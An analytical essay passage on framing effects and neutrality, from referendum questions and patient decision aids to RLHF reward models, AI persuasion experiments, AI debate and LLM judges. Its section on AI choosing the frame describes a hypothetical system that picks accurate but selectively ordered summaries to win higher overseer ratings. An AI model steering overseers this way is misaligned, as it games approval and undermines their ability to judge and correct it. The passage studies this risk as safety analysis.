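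Averaging fails in a different way when the propositions are logically connected. In the reporter example, the person could consider p, q and "if p, then q" in six orders. They accept p in four of the six, accept "if p, then q" in four, and reject q in four. Taking the majority verdict on each proposition returns the inconsistent set of dispositions they started with. There is no majority among complete positions either, because each of the three possible positions results from two orders.

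An even split can also mean either that someone has no preference or that they form a strong one that depends on the order. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A Model of Choice from Lists*, study people who rank the options, possibly with ties, and take the first or last of the best ones on a list. If two options tie for best, a random order will make such a person choose each about half the time, which correctly shows that they have no preference between the two. The person in the worked example is also evenly split across the two orders, but they finish each order with a definite opinion and would presumably object if someone acted on the opposite one. The average is 0.5 for both people, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

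## What would a neutral presentation be, and how close do real attempts come?

If one presentation favoured no verdict, nobody would need to average a person's verdicts over many presentations. People who write referendum questions, encyclopedia articles and leaflets for patients try to produce such a presentation, but they don't agree on what would make it neutral. It might count as neutral because it leaves verdicts unchanged, gives each side equal space, describes the options in matching words, or includes every frame. It might also count as neutral because both sides accept it or because someone picked it at random.

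Scotland's 2014 independence referendum is a good test case because researchers tried several wordings of its question. The Scottish government, run by the pro-independence Scottish National Party (SNP), first proposed a question beginning "Do you agree", but the ballot paper left those words out. *Salmond's question put to the test* (Eaton, 2012) reports a poll by Lord Ashcroft, a former deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, who divided 3,090 people into three groups and gave each group a different wording. In 2021, Ford, Johns and Garry, in *Would the Scots vote for independence?*, randomly gave 2,837 Scots one of three wordings. The Herald (2021) published approximate percentages from that experiment.

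| Wording | For independence, 2012 | For independence, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | 41% | Just over 50% |
| Do you agree or disagree that Scotland should be an independent country? | 39% | Not tested |
| Should Scotland be an independent country? (used in 2014) | Not tested | About 48% |
| Should Scotland become an independent country, or should it remain part of the United Kingdom? | 33% | Not tested |
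| Should Scotland remain in the United Kingdom or leave the United Kingdom? | Not tested | Below 45% |

Each of Ashcroft's groups had about 1,030 people, so the gap between 41 and 39 percent could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 41 and 33 percent is too large for that. Ford and colleagues describe the difference between their highest and lowest results as just about statistically significant.

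### Leaving verdicts unchanged

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why neutrality in the sense of having no effect on what people conclude would be a bad goal for a chatbot. A developer could measure how much conversations with the chatbot shift people's voting intentions, and keep training it until the shift was zero. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to argue against those reasons, hide them or lie about them. Likewise, a leaflet that had no effect on patients who wanted a drug would have to omit the drug's effects on the liver.

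A more reasonable version would let the verdict depend on facts and arguments but not on wording, order or emphasis. This requires an unframed verdict to compare with, and there may not be one. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules, framing effects and starting points inevitably influence what they choose. In one example, the director of a company cafeteria finds that customers' choices depend on the order of the food. The director can choose the order that seems best for the customers, a random order, or one meant to make them fat, but has to choose some order. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that, in such circumstances, a form of paternalism "cannot be avoided". They later called this way of arranging options "choice architecture".

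Critics have objected to that conclusion. The blog Healthcare Economist accepts it only for a government that has already decided to regulate, which must settle the details somehow, and adds that the government could decide not to regulate. Reason's *Why Opting Out Is No "Third Way"*, a review of Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, complains that choice architecture includes anything that affects what someone does, even pointing to the nearest toilet. If the term is that broad, its being unavoidable tells us little about whether officials should use it to steer people. The objections are fair, since a director who puts the food in the order it came off the lorry influences the customers without being paternalistic. But the critics haven't described a cafeteria in which the food is in no order, and the no-effect definition would need one.

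The director also can't find the neutral order by asking customers whether they are content. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example Sunstein used in a debate with the economist Robert Sugden. An insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, she starts with a different plan and prefers that one. Mary endorses the result of either default, so her endorsement doesn't show which default left her preference unaffected.

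Researchers who compare groups can also miss a real effect. Goldin and Reck point out that if frames push different people in different directions, a majority can choose one option under every frame even though a majority prefers the other. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 always vote yes, 20 always vote no, 25 vote yes only under the first wording, and 25 vote yes only under the second. The wording changes how 50 of them vote, but yes gets 55 votes either way, so a pollster would conclude that the wording makes no difference. If those 50 would all prefer the proposal to fail, 70 of the 100 voters are against it.

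### Equal space and matching words

Equal space is the easiest standard to check, since anyone can count words or minutes, but the writer must first decide what gets an equal share. Suppose a treatment has ten minor benefits and one serious risk. The writer could divide the space equally in two ways, and neither is obviously fair. If benefits and risks get a page each, the risk takes up as much room as all ten benefits together. If every point gets a paragraph, the benefits take up ten times as much room as the risk.

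Equal space can also mislead when the evidence strongly favors one side. A reader who knew nothing about the shape of the earth would think the question was open if each side got a page. Stray thinks it would be tiresome to hedge such a well-supported fact every time, though he would include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believed in one. This is sensible, but it means deciding how much space a view gets by judging how strong it is or who is asking.

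Symmetric wording presents the options in the same form, so that neither is marked as the normal one. "Do you agree" is not symmetric because it mentions only one answer. But more than one wording can be symmetric. "Do you agree or disagree" names both responses, and "become an independent country" or "remain part of the United Kingdom" names both outcomes. In Ashcroft's poll, support for independence was six points higher with the "agree or disagree" wording than with the wording that named both outcomes.

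Grammatical symmetry also doesn't guarantee equal appeal. The Electoral Commission, which assesses referendum questions in the UK, recommended the plain verbs "remain" and "leave" for the 2016 vote on European Union membership. After that vote, they were the names of two political camps. Ford and colleagues note that most Scots had sided with Remain, and that some had come to support Scottish independence only because Leave won. These people might be uncomfortable voting for an independence option called "leave". The Herald quotes the law professor Aileen McHarg's view that these words may have been more neutral than yes and no in 2016 but "certainly" weren't by 2021.

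Symmetry may not be the right aim when one option is to carry on as before. A University of Cambridge commentary on the EU question discusses whether the wording should strive for "agnostic neutrality" or start from the UK's existing membership and ask voters whether that should change. The second approach puts some burden on those who want change. People would disagree about whether this is appropriate or biased, depending on whether they think change needs a special justification.

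### Approval from both sides

Stray's own definition of neutrality depends on people's approval of an answer, not on finding the right words or the right amount of space. He proposes that when someone asks an AI system about a controversial topic, it should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. They are asked whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether they would have written it that way. Stray takes the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks editors to write so that all the major participants in a dispute can agree that the article presents their views accurately.

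To see how the definition works, suppose that surveys of two sides give these approval rates for four draft answers.

| Draft | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 20% | 20% |

If the percentages must be the same, only C and D qualify, and C wins. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. By that standard B wins, because at least 55 percent of each side approve of it. The second rule seems better, since more people on both sides approve of B than of C, and it would be odd to reject B just to make the percentages equal.

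Stray tried the idea on the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He asked a small language model several times. One answer said it was not, another said it might be, and a third listed arguments for both views. Stray expects the third to do best, but he did not survey anyone. He also warns that even the best answer might get only 20 percent approval from each side, because people with strong views tend to see careful, balanced reporting as hostile to them.

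The definition has three advantages. It replaces a philosophical question with one a survey can answer, and it allows a neutral answer to be persuasive. It also doesn't assume that the sides have equally good arguments, because Stray bases it on equal respect for the people who hold the views.

But someone has to decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups. He considers this step perhaps the hardest part of the proposal and also a weak point, since an adversary could make a fringe position look popular. When a person is choosing between nursing and accountancy, there are no opposing camps to survey. One could ask nurses and accountants whether a brochure is fair to their work, but they might all approve of one that leaves out what matters most to this person.

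Approval also comes from people who have already made up their minds, but undecided people are the most open to influence. Supporters on both sides might sincerely approve of a text without noticing that whichever case comes first has an advantage with undecided readers. Supporters can also withdraw their approval later. McEwen recounts in *A Question of Fairness?* that both campaigns immediately accepted the final wording for the 2014 referendum. By 2021, many unionists wanted "remain" and "leave" instead, partly because they expected those words to help them.

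### Putting everything side by side

A writer could show all the frames instead of choosing one. Officials deciding between the two disease programmes could read the number of survivors and the number of deaths for each, side by side. This removes the advantage either wording has when it appears alone. But seeing options together can also change people's judgments, and not always for the better.

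Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one, but students who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the like-new one. The difference between the offers of students who saw only one dictionary was weak on its own, but Hsee found a clearer reversal with two applicants for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average salaries that participants would offer.

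| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw both applicants | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Participants saw one applicant | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Most students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but not whether 70 programs is a lot. They therefore rely on the grade when they see one applicant, but when they see both, they can tell that 70 is far more than 10.

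People clearly should compare options in some cases, though not in all. In another of Hsee's experiments, one dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and a second had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay more for the smaller set, but people who saw both would pay more for the larger one. As with Tversky and Kahneman's combined bets, the comparison reveals an advantage that nobody disputes.

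Hsee and colleagues think comparison can also give a feature too much weight. They imagine a shop selling two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one attractive and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. A customer who switches between them can hear the difference and may buy the ugly pair. At home, with nothing to compare them to, the customer no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly speakers every day. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, and that separate evaluation may be better for predicting how a person will experience an option without a comparison.

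Some moral choices aren't settled by either of these goals. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which people imagined resolving a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75 percent found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. Someone who thinks it is petty to resent the neighbour's extra money will trust the comparison, but someone who cares about equal treatment may think it made people focus too much on their own extra $100.

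Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that evaluating options separately and evaluating them together are both unreliable, and that both leave people open to manipulation. The blog Conversable Economist (2018), in a post of the same title, quotes one of Sunstein's examples, in which one CD changer held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent distortion, while another held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent. People would pay more for the 20-disc changer when they saw only one machine and more for the 5-disc changer when they saw both, although most had no idea whether they would hear the difference. A seller could therefore favor the 5-disc changer by displaying the two together, or the 20-disc changer by keeping them apart.

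Telling people how to interpret the numbers, instead of showing them a second option, also involves a choice. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, business school applicants score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. Both scores look good if evaluators know only that the average is 500, but one looks good and the other bad if they know only that it is 600. The difference also looks bigger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Each of these averages and ranges could be true of some group of applicants, so whoever supplies the background has to decide which group is relevant. Sunstein thinks that evaluating an option against the whole range of alternatives would be much better in the right circumstances, but is often not feasible.

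### Choosing a wording at random

If every wording favours someone, a lottery at least prevents anyone from choosing the wording that suits them. Suppose a proposal needs 75 percent of the vote to pass, and 50 percent of voters would approve it under one wording but 90 percent under another. Officials could print half the ballot papers with each wording and hand them out at random. About 70 percent of voters would then approve, so the proposal would fail.

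Suppose the second wording only ever pushes people towards approval. Then 50 percent of voters approve under both wordings, 10 percent reject under both, and 40 percent approve only under the second. Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers gives 50/(50 + 10), so about 83 percent of the people whose votes don't depend on the wording approve. If officials went by that figure, the same proposal would pass.

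An even mix of ballot papers counts half of the other 40 percent, who follow the wording, as approving and half as rejecting, because each voter is equally likely to see either wording. The formula leaves them out. Neither method shows what these voters want, and true support reaches 75 percent only if at least 25 in every 40 of them really favour the proposal.

The result of a random mix also depends on which wordings are in the lottery. If officials add a third wording that is nearly identical to the second and also gets 90 percent approval, average support rises to about 77 percent and the proposal passes. Drawing a single wording for the whole country would be worse, because the proposal would pass or fail depending on the draw. Likewise, if one person's verdict depends on the wording, drawing a wording at random for that person leaves the verdict to chance.

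Choosing at random can also waste knowledge. If one order of the food was known to be better for customers, few people would want the cafeteria director to arrange it by lottery. A lottery is most attractive when nobody has a good reason to prefer one frame, or when those who do can't be trusted with the choice.

### Testing referendum questions

UK law requires the Electoral Commission to assess whether voters will understand a proposed referendum question. The Commission also assesses the introductory text and the possible answers, as it explains in a report on a Welsh referendum question. Its guidelines require a neutral question, which the Electoral Commission (2015) defines as one that doesn't mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favourably than another.

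The Commission hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to test the Scottish question. According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, researchers interviewed 203 people and held ten focus groups with another 62 in late 2012. Participants found the proposed question clear and could answer it as they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence widely thought that "Do you agree" might lead people towards yes. They expected the words to influence only people who were very undecided or "easily led". One voter, quoted in Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (2013), felt free to say no but said that "it goes against the grain". The Scottish Affairs Committee of the House of Commons had also received a school exam question that asked 16-year-olds to explain why a question beginning this way was biased. Ipsos recommended "Should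 Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish government accepted the change.

McEwen welcomes the new wording but points out that it couldn't satisfy the Commission's requirement that a question be unambiguous. Nobody could say exactly what independence would involve, because that depended on later negotiations over matters such as the currency. Voters who imagined different outcomes were in a sense answering different questions, whatever the wording.

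The EU question was harder. Parliament's draft was a yes-or-no question asking whether the UK should remain a member. A post on an LSE blog quotes the Commission's 2013 finding that people saw some bias in every yes-or-no version that made the UK's existing membership clear. In 2015 the Commission ran five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones, and heard from campaigners. It judged that the draft was not significantly leading, but recommended adding "or leave the European Union" because some campaigners and voters thought the draft favoured staying in. The draft mentioned only that option and made it the yes answer. The Commission worried that the losing side might not accept the result.

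Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, doubt that the new question was free of bias. They accept that it doesn't seem to push a voter in the polling booth, but they think "leave" works better than "remain" in a campaign slogan. Two groups had already put "leave" in their names, while the main campaign on the other side called itself Britain Stronger in Europe. Renwick and Hazell also note that the Commission received many submissions that echoed one from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave, while Labour sent no official submission. The Commission acknowledged that these responses might not represent the public. Still, if neutrality depends on which wording people complain about, a well-organised side can influence the result by complaining more.

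In a Survation poll, published as What UK Thinks' *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission* (2015), 40 percent approved of the new wording, 12 percent disapproved and 44 percent did neither. Applying Stray's test would require separate figures for people who wanted to remain and people who wanted to leave, which the published results don't include.

The Commission's interviews can reveal that people misunderstand a word or feel pushed by it, but with a couple of hundred participants they can't measure an effect of two or three points on the vote. Polls that assign wordings at random can, although their respondents answer a surprise question without having just been through a long campaign. Matt Qvortrup, a political scientist who has studied referendums, told The Sunday Post that the wording is unimportant. Ford and colleagues agree that a campaign would give voters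 time to think before they saw the ballot paper. But they found differences between wordings even after Scots had argued about independence for a decade, and they add that the question can shape the campaign itself.

Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that "Do you agree" favoured yes and that the Commission was right to remove it, but they don't show that the question left on the ballot paper was neutral. Researchers can remove a bias by comparing a question with and without the suspect words, but to show that none remains, they would have to know how people would have voted under a neutral question, which is what they are trying to find. The Herald called the 2014 wording the most neutral of the three in the 2021 experiment, but the experiment showed only that its result fell between those of the other two. If the researchers had replaced the "remain" and "leave" wording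 with one that favoured yes even more strongly than "Do you agree", then "Do you agree" would have been in the middle.

### Decision aids for patients

Doctors use decision aids, such as booklets, videos and websites, to help patients choose between treatments when the best choice depends on what the patient cares about. Under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, writers should describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail and give probabilities in both positive and negative terms. For example, a patient would read that 85 of 100 people survive an operation and that 15 die. A good decision aid also shows the options side by side.

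These aids change what patients choose. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 105 trials. Patients who used a decision aid knew more about their options, had more accurate ideas of the risks, and were somewhat less likely to choose major elective surgery. A fair aid should reduce surgery if patients without one overestimate its benefits, but an aid that made the risks unduly vivid could also reduce it, through a framing effect. The drop in surgery fits both explanations, but the improvement in patients' knowledge supports the first.

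The standards are most useful against faults that a reviewer can identify, such as giving a survival rate for one treatment and a death rate for another. They give less guidance when two accurate formats affect patients differently. Developers still disagree, for instance, about whether to include stories from former patients alongside the statistics.

### Letting frames compete

Political scientists have studied a less tidy remedy, which is to give people arguments from both sides instead of one neutral text. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that most framing experiments give each person a single frame, whereas in politics opponents usually answer each other. In one of their experiments, people considered whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Some read an argument about free speech, some an argument about the risk of violence, and some both. People who read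 only one argument shifted towards its conclusion, even against their general principles. Those who read both were more likely to take the position that fitted their principles.

Also in 2004, James Druckman tested whether competing frames reduce framing effects in problems with equivalent wordings, including the disease problem. Of more than 550 participants, some read one wording, some read both, and some discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same wording or different ones. The framing effect shrank greatly, and sometimes disappeared, when people read both wordings or talked with people who had read the other one. Discussion reduced it less when everyone in the group had read the same wording, so it seems that encountering the other frame helped, and not just talking. This fits the evidence that extra thought about a single version barely reduces framing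 effects.

These results are encouraging, but the disappearance of the average effect doesn't prove that people's verdicts are right or that each person's verdict is stable. In Druckman's experiment, people who had seen both wordings reached about the same verdicts whichever came first. They may have worked out what they preferred, or the opposing effects of the two wordings may have cancelled out.

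Opposing arguments don't always cancel out, either. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and Druckman tested arguments about the extremist rally and about limits on city growth. They first had other people rate how persuasive the arguments were, so that they could pair strong arguments with strong or weak ones. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one, the strong one had more influence, and repeating the weak one made little difference. Weak arguments sometimes moved people towards the other side. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition between frames changes their influence but doesn't eliminate it.

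Whether this is a flaw depends on why the strong arguments were strong. If they persuaded people by giving better reasons, competition worked as it should. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found an argument, and an argument can persuade by appealing to fear or to a familiar symbol. The same doubt applies to proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Competition makes it harder for one side to win by keeping the other side's case out of view, and it has some of the best experimental support of all the remedies. It works less well when both cases are equally good but one is presented more attractively.

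## What changes when an AI presents the arguments or learns from the answers?

Unlike a ballot paper or a patient's leaflet, an AI system can change in response to its readers, because developers train many systems on people's ratings of earlier answers. A frame that affects those ratings can therefore affect both what a system learns about people and how it later presents things to them.

### How ratings become a reward

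Developers usually train language models on people's verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, people mark which of two answers they prefer, or rate answers one at a time. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

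The reward model gives each answer a score, R. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Developers fit the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. If 70 percent of people prefer answer a to answer b, and no other data affect the two scores, R(a) − R(b) is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

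Suppose raters say which of the two disease programmes an assistant should recommend, and they respond as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Under the "saved" wording, 72 percent prefer the certain programme, so the reward model would score it 0.94 higher than the risky one. Under the "die" wording, 22 percent prefer it, and it would score 1.27 lower. If developers collect half of the ratings under each wording and don't record which wording each rating came from, 47 percent of the combined ratings favour the certain programme, and it would score 0.12 lower. The reward model would treat the programmes as almost equally good, although a large majority favoured the certain programme under the "saved" wording and the risky one under the "die" wording.

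If the wording is part of the answer that people rate, it is also part of the reward model's input. A recommendation can then score higher when it mentions survivors than when it mentions deaths, and training will push the language model towards talking about survivors.

### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the preferences people reported without changing what they valued. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. One can judge a route by the points it collects or by how close it comes to the best possible play. The two criteria can favor different routes, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

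When the screen displayed one of these measures for each route, participants' answers moved towards it, even though nobody had told them to use it. Each group had about 40 people. Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards counting points, but three other rewordings did not clearly have the intended effect. These tests had only nine or ten people per group.

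Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard such influence as useful. A developer can choose the question that fits the assumptions of the training method, and in most of their tests this led to better learned rewards. They could check this because they had written the scoring rules themselves, whereas nobody has the correct scores for a choice between disease programmes. The reworded questions also differ in meaning, so this isn't a pure framing effect. It shows that people asked "Which do you prefer?" can be left to decide what they are judging, and that developers can determine this through what they display.

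How well an AI predicts a person's choices also depends on the form of the answers it learns from. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that received a person's 13 choices predicted 74 percent of their later ones, and an agent that received the written instructions predicted 71 percent. The gap is small, but people who often chose as in Allais's puzzle were harder to predict from either source, especially from their instructions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

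### How steady the ratings are

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many of the ratings used in training express a preference at all. They analysed two existing datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated replies from AI systems, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When the same person had rated two nearly identical items, the researchers called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

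The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because four of its seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one version asked for more graphic cruelty than the other. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17 percent of ratings were more than 30 points apart. In one of these pairs, both requests asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but in different technical terms. The average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and one person rated them 100 and 0.

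That looks like a framing effect. The responses to a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software look less like one. Although 22 percent of people rated the two questions more than 30 points apart, the averages were 48 and 49. If the wording had pushed most people in the same direction, the averages would differ more. Some people may have responded to the wording in opposite ways, but many may have rated inconsistently, as PRISM's raters often did even when the wording stayed the same.

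The researchers also tested wording directly, with only 15 people and two pairs of requests. Average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for one of them. This is too little evidence to say how common such effects are.

Their most striking results come from grouping the requests in PluriHarms by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and checking how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. Removing the people whose ratings varied most flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The steadier half of the raters saw more harm, with average ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The paper reports this gap as the shift in average ratings caused by the filtering, but if both halves rated equally many requests, dropping one of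 them would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The results show that a system's model of what people consider harmful can depend heavily on whose ratings developers keep, though neither result is about wording. The consistency measure would count someone as inconsistent for carefully distinguishing mild privacy problems from serious ones, and as consistent for rating every privacy request at 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would make a reward model better.

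### When the system chooses the frame

Unsteady ratings are a bigger problem when the system can choose the presentation and is rewarded for approval, because the errors then don't cancel out.

Suppose an AI system has to recommend one of two plans for a small hospital to an overseer. Plan X closes the hospital and moves its patients to a larger one. This would save 30 lives a year, but 5,000 people would live farther from emergency care. Plan Y keeps the hospital open and hires more specialists. The system can write two accurate summaries of each plan that contain the same facts, one opening with the plan's main benefit and the other with its main drawback. The table shows how the overseer would rate each plan, from 0 to 1, after reading each summary.

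| | Benefit first | Cost first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| Plan Y | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Plan Y has the higher average and the higher worst case, but a system that picks the highest-rated combination of plan and summary will recommend plan X and open with the 30 lives. Its summary is accurate and complete, so a fact-checker would find no fault with it.

The problem grows with the number of presentations the system can choose from. Suppose the overseer always rates plan Y at 0.70, while ratings of plan X vary with the summary, following a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest-rated of two summaries would get plan X about 0.66 on average, the highest of ten about 0.75, and the highest of a hundred about 0.85. With ten summaries to choose from, the system can usually get plan X rated above plan Y. Choosing summaries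 this way favours the options whose ratings depend most on presentation, and for those options a high rating is the weakest evidence that the overseer would endorse them.

If openings that lead with benefits earn higher ratings, training makes them more common, even if the system doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. In Christiano's proposal, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. If those actions include ways of informing Hugh, Arthur can also end up favouring the framings that raise ratings. Developers could score each plan by its average or worst rating over several summaries, which would favour plan Y here, but someone would have to decide which summaries to include.

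A rule against saying anything false would still help in many cases. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories. This is to be expected when most of the facts are on one side. But in the hospital example, the facts support both plans to some extent, and a true summary can lead with either.

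### How far AI systems can move people's verdicts

Experiments show how much an AI system can influence people when its goal is to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers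 by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The systems changed verdicts mainly by choosing and supplying considerations, so the results are more about emphasis than about rewording the same content. The systems also had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't show how often a system trained only for approval would do the same.

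When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A judgment that mostly disappears within a year is unlikely to be one the person would endorse on reflection. But an overseer often has to decide on a plan the same day, and a system rewarded for approval benefits even if the overseer later has doubts.

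Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more natural conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

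Other evidence suggests that people don't resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested when people saw its persuasive purpose and exact instructions before the conversation. A more likely explanation for the weaker effect of hidden persuasion is that a chatbot that waits for an economic policy to come up may rarely get to argue about it, whereas the open conversation was only about that policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies.

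This is less reassuring for an overseer who asks an AI system for a briefing. They have raised the topic and will read the whole answer, as in the open conversation. But they expect information and don't know that the briefing favours one side, as with the covert chatbot. Neither condition combined these features.

### Opposing AI advocates

One remedy is to give the other side an AI advocate too. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge, with each system rewarded for winning. In the hospital example, the system arguing against plan X would gain by bringing up the 5,000 people who would live further from emergency care, so the overseer would see more than the flattering summary.

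Debate is most promising when one side relies on a falsehood, because its opponent can expose it. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory. But a summary that opens with 30 saved lives contains no falsehood to correct, so the opponent can only offer a different emphasis, and the verdict may then depend on who speaks last. In the belief-adjustment model, changing the order of two strong opposing arguments turned rejection into approval.

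The rules of a debate also have to prevent one side from winning by making more claims than the other can answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims, and an unconstrained AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An opponent with the same space couldn't answer all of them. Limiting a system to human length and speed cut this to about 12, which suggests that strict limits would help. These conversations were one-sided, though, and two equally prolific systems might offset each other, as strong opposing arguments did in Chong and Druckman's experiments. If so, neither side would have an advantage in fluency, but the judge would still have to decide how much the lives saved matter compared with the longer journeys.

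### AI models in place of the person

Another remedy is to have an AI model predict or replace the person's verdict. Developers already use language models to judge other models' answers. Unlike with a human judge, developers can restart a model without any memory of the previous conversation. They can therefore have it judge the same arguments in a thousand different orders and wordings and average the verdicts, which was only hypothetical for a person, although someone still has to choose the weights.

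Models are also sensitive to framing. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 model judges whether a text had some property, such as toxicity, and separately whether it lacked that property. Answering yes to both is a contradiction, so this is a stricter test than the disease problem. Across four tasks, the rate of conflicting answers ranged from 5.7 percent for GPT-5-mini to 66 percent for a very small Llama model. Larger models were usually more consistent, though one mid-sized model contradicted itself on 71 percent of the toxicity questions and only 4 percent of the grammar questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better.

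The wordings differ more in the other 2026 studies. In *Framing Matters* (2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues rewrote thousands of moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and family conflicts while trying to keep the facts the same. On average, the new framing reversed 28.6 percent of three small models' decisions. Part of this is instability, since ordinary paraphrases reversed 11 to 23 percent, depending on the model and the type of rewriting. Descriptions that appealed to a particular value had the largest effect, reversing 36 to 47 percent of decisions. But one example changes a post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and many people would say those descriptions report different facts. Making an option more vivid reversed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

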